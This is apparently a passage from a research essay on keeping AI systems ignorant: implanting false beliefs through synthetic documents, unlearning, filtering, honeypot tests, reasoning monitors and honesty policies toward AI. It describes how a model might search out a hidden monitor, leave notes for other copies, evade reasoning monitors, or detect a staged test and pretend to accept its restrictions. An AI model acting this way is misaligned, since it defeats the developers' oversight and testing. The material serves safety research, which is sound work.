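| Qwen3-14B, ordinary SDF | 31.4 | 38.6 | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 69.7 | 63.0 | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 78.0 | 86.5 | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary SDF | 22.6 | 50.3 | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 66.1 | 81.2 | 97.8% |

Putting a tag at the start of every document, as Slocum and colleagues did, also reduced the drift. With ordinary SDF, it cut the average probability for made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%. But the models then showed the intended behaviour less.

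*What happens when you train models on false facts* found related damage. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap its probes measured between simple true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on a falsehood, but hardly changed after training on ordinary conversations. Training on maths problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so unusual text of any kind may cause some of the effect.

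The grafted models suggest that SDF doesn't work by making models gullible, and that a model with its judgement intact wouldn't necessarily reject the falsehood. They kept most of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, yet believed in the implanted things at least as firmly as the damaged models did. On five false facts, grafting implanted the beliefs a little less strongly than ordinary SDF, scoring 82 compared with 93. However, the models had to answer quickly in these tests and had no chance to investigate.

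### How easily an implanted belief reverses

A model that drops a belief in one conversation can return to it in the next. Gemini 3 accepted the current date once it could search, but in a new conversation without the search tool or a saved note, it would again assume it was 2024.

Further training can remove the belief from the weights, but this seems to depend on how plausible the falsehood is. In the discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one of the researchers recalls finetuning a model on documents of which half supported a false claim and half denied it in the plain form that works. Belief in the more egregious claims fell to nearly 0%. This result is unpublished and recalled from memory, and the model trained on both sides at once, whereas a deployed system would encounter the denials after learning the falsehood. Still, it suggests that the truth has an advantage when the rest of the model's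 knowledge supports it.

Further training on public text would probably not change the false belief about the review schedule, because news articles and textbooks won't mention how the company reviews its code. The company's own records could reverse the belief, so a developer that continues to train the model on its work would have to exclude those records.

### Two opposing trends

Larger models seem to absorb falsehoods at least as well as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues saw this in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and *Negation Neglect* extends the finding to one with 397 billion. But more capable systems reason for longer, use more tools and carry out longer tasks, so they have more chances to meet contrary evidence and act on it. Implantation experiments mostly measure how well models absorb falsehoods, because the models in them only answer questions.

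The first trend may not last. One commenter on *Negation Neglect* thinks the results suggest that SDF works for somewhat surprising reasons and is therefore less likely to keep working. If models learn falsehoods despite clear warnings, implantation depends partly on a flaw in how they learn, which developers may fix for unrelated reasons. The researchers suspect that models have seen too few documents with such warnings to learn what they imply. They tried to teach this on a small scale and got mixed or negative results.

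To separate the two trends, researchers have to measure how firmly a model holds a false belief before it starts work and whether it still holds the belief afterwards. They could implant the same falsehoods in models of several sizes from one family, adjusting the number of training documents until all the models gave the false answers equally often. They would then give the models long tasks in which acting on the falsehoods causes failures, without mentioning that anything is wrong. Only some copies of each model would have a search tool. After the tasks, the researchers would ask about the falsehoods in a new session, with and without the model's saved notes.

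If larger models needed fewer documents to adopt a false belief but dropped it more often while working on tasks, both trends would be real, and the second would matter more for systems with tools. If they kept the belief even after repeated failures and with search available, better reasoning would not be enough to make them discard a well-made falsehood. The researchers would also need to implant some *true* beliefs and give the models misleading evidence against them. A model that dropped those just as readily would be generally unsure of its beliefs, not good at detecting falsehoods.

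### Acting as if something were true

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to get the behaviour without the false belief. An agent can know that some event $X$ is very unlikely and still act as if it were certain, if its goals take account only of what happens when $X$ is true. Let $U$ be the agent's original utility, the measure of how well it achieves its goals. The developer replaces it with a new one, $U'$, that equals $U$ if $X$ is true and zero if it isn't. Then

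$$\mathbb{E}[U']=P(X)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid X].$$

If the agent can't affect the probability of $X$, the act with the highest expected $U'$ is the one that would be best if $X$ were certain. This holds however unlikely the agent thinks $X$ is, as long as the probability isn't zero.

In the earlier example, plan A yields 10 if H is true and nothing if it is false, while plan B yields 6 either way. An agent with an implanted belief that H is false chooses B, but if it has any doubt, it has a reason to check. Now suppose the agent's goals count only the cases in which H is false. Plan A is then worth nothing to it and plan B is worth $6(1-p)$, where $p$ is its credence in H, so it chooses B unless it is certain that H is true. Good's theorem still holds, but the gain from checking is zero because no answer about H would give the agent a reason to prefer A.

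This avoids most of the problems with implanted falsehoods. The agent has no false belief for evidence to contradict, so the developer doesn't have to falsify neighbouring facts, keep the agent away from search tools or deceive it. Its other predictions and its sense of what is real can stay as good as before.

The difficulty is then in setting the agent's goals rather than its beliefs. Nobody knows how to give a language model a utility function this precise, and Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that training shapes goals less reliably than beliefs. But evidence doesn't correct a goal the way it corrects a belief, so the arrangement might last if a developer could set it up. Telling a model to pretend is a poor substitute, since the pretending models that Slocum and colleagues tested gave up the falsehood easily.

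The method suits an $X$ that the agent can't influence, such as the outcome of a random physical process. If the programming model cared only about cases in which nobody reviews code at weekends, it would have a reason to get the weekend reviews abolished, since a higher $P(X)$ raises its expected utility. The method also doesn't help in a honeypot test, because it changes the model's goals, and the company wants to learn what the model would do with its existing goals if it thought nobody was looking.

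## What imposed ignorance can still do for safety

Imposed ignorance can be useful even if it is temporary. It has to last until whoever is trying to undo it gives up or the developer no longer needs it. That could be an hour for a test, or years for a system that might turn against its developer.

### Misuse by people with modest skill

Removing knowledge from a model prevents misuse only if recovering it takes more work than the user is willing to do. An amateur who gets useless answers about viruses from a model trained on filtered data can try more jailbreaks, but the model has little knowledge for them to extract. Retraining the model would take suitable text and some skill. The pull toward accuracy hardly matters here, because the user is the one trying to recover the knowledge.

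If people can download the model, though, the amateur doesn't have to do the retraining. One skilled person can restore the knowledge and publish the new weights. An open model's ignorance therefore has to withstand retraining by the most capable person willing to share the result. A company that keeps its weights private avoids this problem unless somebody steals them.

Agents create a different problem, because they do work the user would otherwise have to do. O'Brien and colleagues thought a filtered model with a search tool would give a malicious user little extra help, since the user could run the same searches. This argument is weaker for an agent that can find forty papers, read them all and work out how they fit together, which an amateur can't do. The developer then has to rely mainly on refusals and controls over the search tool. Filtering still helps a little, because it forces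 the agent to run searches that the developer can see.

False information about a dangerous subject may work quite well against amateurs, who are the least able to recognise it. But it can also mislead honest users. People could get around the false information by compiling lists of the false claims, or by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers with an outside source.

### Systems that might act against their developers

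An AI system could try to undo its own ignorance without a malicious user's help. The programming model could look for the monitor during thousands of ordinary tasks, and any copy that found it could leave a note for the others. But hiding one company's monitoring is a fairly small job compared with the most ambitious proposal of this kind, which is to keep an AI system ignorant of people.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) recommends more work on AI designs that do without "human models", meaning what a system learns about human preferences, thinking or behaviour, mainly because such designs would be easier to check. In its example, if a system that designs a city's public transport has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that looks good to them but isn't.

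Some illustrative figures show the size of the effect. Suppose half the designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of those. If the system knows nothing about people, the inspectors might wrongly approve 10% of the bad designs, so an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the system has learned what inspectors find convincing, they might approve 60% of the bad designs, and the chance falls to

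$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.6}=60\%.$$

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. They concede that ignorance of people doesn't remove the problem completely. If developers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system until they like the result, they may eventually select a system that fools them, even though it has no model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than it would be with a system that does model people.

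They have other reasons too. Manipulating people is much easier with a good understanding of psychology. Mistakes in a system's programming could also be worse if its goals refer to people. A system that accidentally pursues the opposite of its intended goal would probably do less harm if that goal concerned abstract puzzles. And a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

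A related proposal, STEM AI, would confine a system to science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal processing to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a system could still be valuable, for example by predicting how proteins fold. But it couldn't help with research on aligning AI systems with human aims, because its safety would depend on it not reasoning about humans. It might therefore speed up dangerous technology without making later AI systems any safer. It could also build another model that does reason about humans.

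### Whether a system could stay ignorant of people

The main objection is that a system can learn about people from almost anything people have made. A transport plan depends on where people live and when they travel. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. A system trained on thousands of exam problems, for instance, might learn that examiners like whole-number answers. The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* suggest that a model can combine such clues during training without seeing them together in its prompt.

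One reply is that it matters how much a system knows about people. Knowing that examiners like whole numbers doesn't help a system frighten or flatter them, and a system for physics needs far less knowledge of people than one for sales. Partial ignorance could also make a system easier to monitor, because a monitor may be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, even if it can't tell honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

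This reply is fairly strong for a narrow system, but a useful general system has to know what people want. Each yes-or-no answer about their wishes at best halves the range of what they might mean, and a request such as "design a good transport system" leaves a very wide range. People who oversee a system's reasoning also teach it about themselves, because their feedback shows what reasoning they approve of. A developer who wanted to keep a system completely ignorant of people would have to give up much of this oversight. That could be a bad trade, since oversight might catch faults unrelated to manipulation.

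Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video from people. Today's language models learn from human text, so it is too late to keep them ignorant of people in general. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models are closer to the original idea, because they learn only from biological sequences and can still be useful to researchers. A programming model has to understand instructions and guess what its users mean, so a developer could at most keep it ignorant of particular people, such as the staff who review its work.

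### Delay and visibility

Imposing ignorance might also be worthwhile even if it only slows a system down and makes its efforts visible. A very capable system may be able to rederive what its developer removed, but this probably takes more time and more explicit reasoning than recalling it. A monitor that reads the reasoning could then step in. Roger makes a similar case for removing ideas that a system could reinvent.

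A commenter on the distillation work by Lee and colleagues proposes using ignorance to protect the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. The developer would filter out discussion of how people do this monitoring, distill the model, and test whether the new one was harder to train to fool a monitor. The developer could then train a smaller, faster model to reach the same results in more written steps, so that people could read more of its reasoning. This is only a proposal, but the first part resembles the filtering that Rathi and Radford suggested.

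Delay is most useful when a system can't save its progress. Suppose rederiving a subject takes 100 hours of reasoning, and the company clears the system's notes after every eight-hour session. The system has to start again each time unless it stores partial results elsewhere, and the company can search for those.

Monitoring works less well when a system has many chances to rederive the knowledge. If 100 runs rederive it and the monitor stops 95, five still succeed, and one of those could pass the knowledge on. Training the model on the monitor's decisions could also teach it to hide its reasoning, since runs that the monitor missed would score better. Stopping a run without training on the result doesn't have this effect, because the weights stay the same.

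Reports on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, weaken the case for relying on visibility. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning. A year earlier, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model with more of this control may also be better at leaving things out of its reasoning, though Forkast describes the rise as an improvement.

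Part of the concern is Astra's design. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

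OpenAI concludes that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that the model hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall.

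If that is right, a system would still leave a visible record when rederiving something difficult, such as a large part of virology. Small inferences would be the first to disappear from that record. If only 32 companies could have built a system, it might identify the right one without writing anything down. It might also guess how the monitoring scheme works if a few clues are enough, so the company shouldn't count on seeing the system work that out.

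### Ignorance that a system accepts

A doctor in a blinded drug trial doesn't know which patients are taking the drug. The doctor could perhaps find out by opening a sealed list or paying attention to side effects, but doesn't try because knowing would spoil the trial. An AI system that understood why a subject was off limits could accept its ignorance in the same way and not look. Yudkowsky's epistemic exclusion requires something like this of a system that can change itself.

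This fits with Good's theorem, which applies only when looking itself does no harm. The doctor wants the trial to be valid, and looking at the list would compromise it. A system that cared about why it was kept ignorant would have a similar reason not to look, even if the knowledge would help with its current task.

A system's willingness to stay ignorant helps most where removing information works least well. Filtering can't stop a search engine from returning a page about the monitor, but a willing system could close the page, avoid searching further, and tell the company what it had seen.

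Removal isn't redundant, though, because a system can't decide to stop knowing something. If the details of the monitor are in its weights, the system can decline to use them, but they may still influence its plans. Removal makes the system ignorant, and its acceptance of that ignorance then helps to keep it ignorant. Removal also offers some protection if someone jailbreaks or steals the system, when its acceptance may no longer matter.

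The developer could also be wrong about whether the system accepts the arrangement. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is pretending, and a system that tries to recover the removed knowledge has a 40% chance of success. If the developer relies on acceptance alone, there is a 5% chance that it is running a hostile system that knows how the monitor works. Removing the knowledge as well lowers this to $0.05\times0.4=2\%$. If the system is pretending, removal has to work without its cooperation, so a developer shouldn't weaken the filter because the system seems willing.

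To avoid a subject, a system also has to know roughly what the subject is and recognise it when it comes up. A developer can name virology without revealing much, but if the company asks its programming model not to investigate the monitoring, the model learns that monitoring exists. Barez and colleagues warn of tensions between unlearning and other safety mechanisms, and unlearning could create one here by removing the system's ability to recognise the subject. Rathi and Radford's results are more encouraging, since their filtered models could still recognise medical questions and learn to refuse them.

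The company can't easily tell whether a model accepts being kept ignorant of a subject or only pretends to if the model has never had a chance to look. The company could leave a false page about the monitor where the model can easily find it and see whether the model opens it. But that test requires deceiving the model, and if the model finds out, it has less reason to trust the company's explanation of why the subject is off limits.

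### False beliefs that last only for a test

A false belief used in a test has to last only until the test ends. If the developer then deletes the tested copy of the system, it doesn't matter whether that copy would have remembered the truth later. The belief may not have to be very deep either, as Wang and colleagues found with their honeypot model. But the test fails if the system works out that the belief is false and hides this, and a more capable system is more likely to do both.

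If the developer wants to keep using the copy, they must remove the belief, which may be easier than removing ordinary knowledge. Deeb and Roger later found an error in one of their four datasets, the invented birthdays they had taught a model by finetuning. On the corrected data, retraining could no longer recover the unlearned birthdays, though it could still recover unlearned facts from the model's original training. This is only one dataset, but the result suggests that researchers shouldn't judge unlearning by facts they have just added.

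Even if each test is brief, developers want to keep running tests for years. Later models may learn from published accounts of earlier tests what staged situations look like. They may then suspect that real situations are staged, including ones in which the developer badly needs them to believe what it tells them.

### What deception costs

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, is mostly about this loss of trust. Finnveden wants developers to be able to make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from their own. A developer might offer a system compensation for revealing its goals, trying its hardest on a test of its abilities, or helping with safety research. The system would have to believe the offer, and it has good reason not to, because developers control what it sees and remembers and often put it in invented situations.

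Suppose a real offer is worth 100 to the system, and accepting any offer, real or fake, means giving up something worth 5. The system should accept if it thinks the offer has more than a 5% chance of being real. If developers have made 99 fake offers for every real one, that chance is 1%, and the system should refuse. When the offer is real, both sides then miss a deal that would have benefited them.

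An implanted falsehood can do similar damage if the system discovers it. If the programming model learns that the company lied about weekend reviews, it may also doubt the company's true statements. Deceiving a system could also wrong it, if AI systems have interests that matter morally. Finnveden thinks some deception could still be acceptable, but counts sincerely begging a system for trust and then immediately betraying it among the worst cases.

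He accepts three uses of falsehoods: false information about dangerous subjects, confusion about the system's circumstances and safeguards, and tests that include honeypots. He thinks these differ enough from honest negotiation for a developer to keep them separate. He would tell some copies of the system about the practice and give them a chance to object. Experiments that put a model in strange situations just to study its behaviour are harder to fit into this arrangement, because a system that expects endless invented situations may doubt every situation. But he considers them too useful for alignment research to give up.

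Finnveden suggests that a developer could get most of the benefit of these falsehoods without strictly deceiving the system, by telling it that some of what it has learned about a subject is false but not which parts. If a random 10% of the claims it has learned are false, and a dangerous project depends on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 are true is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

However, this openness gives up the main advantage of an implanted falsehood: the system sees no reason to check it. A system that knows some of its beliefs are false has a reason to look for the truth whenever the subject matters to its work. Openness therefore works better for safeguards against misuse than for hiding a monitor from a system with a search tool.

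### Proposals for honesty toward AI systems

Finnveden proposes three policies that a developer could combine. The first is never to deceive a system about deals or test it with situations that closely resemble them. The second is to choose a piece of text, called an "honesty string", and always tell the truth when it is present. The developer would block users from entering the string, so that nobody else could use it to make a lie convincing. The third is to compensate a system if it is harmed by helping people, especially if someone had deceived it. The developer would save the model and records of what happened, so that people could work out fair compensation later.

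Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026), presented as a rough research note, turns these ideas into rules for an imaginary AI company. The company would train its models to recognise special tags, and put statements it especially wants them to trust between those tags. It would log every authorised use of the tags and publish a compliance report each quarter. False statements could still appear between the tags in the original training data, where people might be discussing the tags. The company could also test a model with false tagged statements if the model had to withstand any input, the company couldn't filter out the tags, and it had taught the model not to rely on them. Researchers could create a model that didn't know about the policy, but they could not make false offers of cooperation to it.

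The draft would partly conflict with keeping a model ignorant of its monitoring. It calls for the company to train models on internal records of how it carries out the policy, including staff messages, documents and code, where this is possible and not too costly. Those records would help a model judge whether the company keeps its word, but they might also describe tests and safeguards that the company wants to hide. The company could filter out those parts, but the draft forbids filtering to hide policy violations, so the company would have to show that it had removed only security details.

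### Documents a model could recognise as fabricated

Forethought hopes that a public record will help convince later models that the policy is real. A company could fake such a record, but Forethought thinks advanced models may be able to tell real internet conversations from synthetic ones. That ability could also cause problems for developers who use synthetic documents to shape what models believe or value.

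In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used about 3,000 such documents to try to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more compassionate toward animals. According to the documents, Berkeley research had found that ordinary training to be helpful and honest leads AI systems to care about non-human beings too. The template attributed confirmation of this claim to an institution chosen from a list and called for "realistic statistics". Brazilek and Tidmarsh also repeated key phrases on purpose, which would make the documents easier to recognise as a group.

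The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison is uneven because the first model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Its advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. In another comparison, after similar further training, a model trained on animal documents still scored 11 percentage points higher than one trained on documents about urban density, so some of the effect may last.

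Brazilek and Tidmarsh consider the objection that a smarter model, or one that had read about the technique, would recognise the documents as synthetic and ignore them or even act against them. They reply that models still learn from obviously synthetic text, which agrees with the results of *Negation Neglect*. They also argue that developers needn't hide what they are doing. If a model believes that such documents change models, the best way to imitate a model that has read them is to behave as the documents describe, whoever wrote them.

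That second reply works for a system that is trying to predict how a model like itself would behave, but not for one that has its own goals and asks whether the Berkeley research ever took place. A developer who wants a system to keep a value after asking that question would do better to give it honest reasons for the value, since discovering where the documents came from wouldn't refute those reasons.

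### Where each tool is most likely to fail

Most of the experimental evidence in this table comes from models much smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

| Tool | Purpose | Most likely point of failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Preventing misuse; hiding facts from the system | The system finds the knowledge through search, its prompt or later training | O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted long retraining but could use an abstract in the prompt |
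| Unlearning | Preventing misuse when the company controls the weights | Further training restores knowledge still in the weights | Lee and colleagues report that a few steps of finetuning can reverse current methods |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | Preventing misuse, including of open models | Poor suppression passes the knowledge to the new model; search can also supply it | Lee and colleagues matched perfect filtering at 60–80% of the computing cost in their strongest results, with weaker results on hazardous knowledge |
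| False information about hazards | Misleading amateurs | Users compare the answers with an outside source | Wang and colleagues' jailbroken models gave false instructions, at least one of them obviously false |
| False belief about safeguards | Hindering a system that might act badly | The system's own work produces results that contradict the belief | Slocum and colleagues' models kept plausible falsehoods under challenge, but had no long tasks or search tools |
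| False belief during a test | Seeing how a system behaves when it thinks nobody is watching | The system recognises the test and plays along | Wang and colleagues' honeypot model acted on a claim that it rejected in direct comparison |
| Keeping a system from modelling people | Preventing manipulation; making its work easier to check | Human-made data and feedback reveal what people are like | Kumar and Garrabrant give arguments, not experiments |
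| Removal combined with monitoring of reasoning | Delaying rederivation and making it visible | The system makes the inference without writing it down | OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors in adversarial tests |
| Accepted ignorance | Keeping a willing system from looking | The system only pretends to accept | Yudkowsky describes the idea and its difficulties, without experiments |
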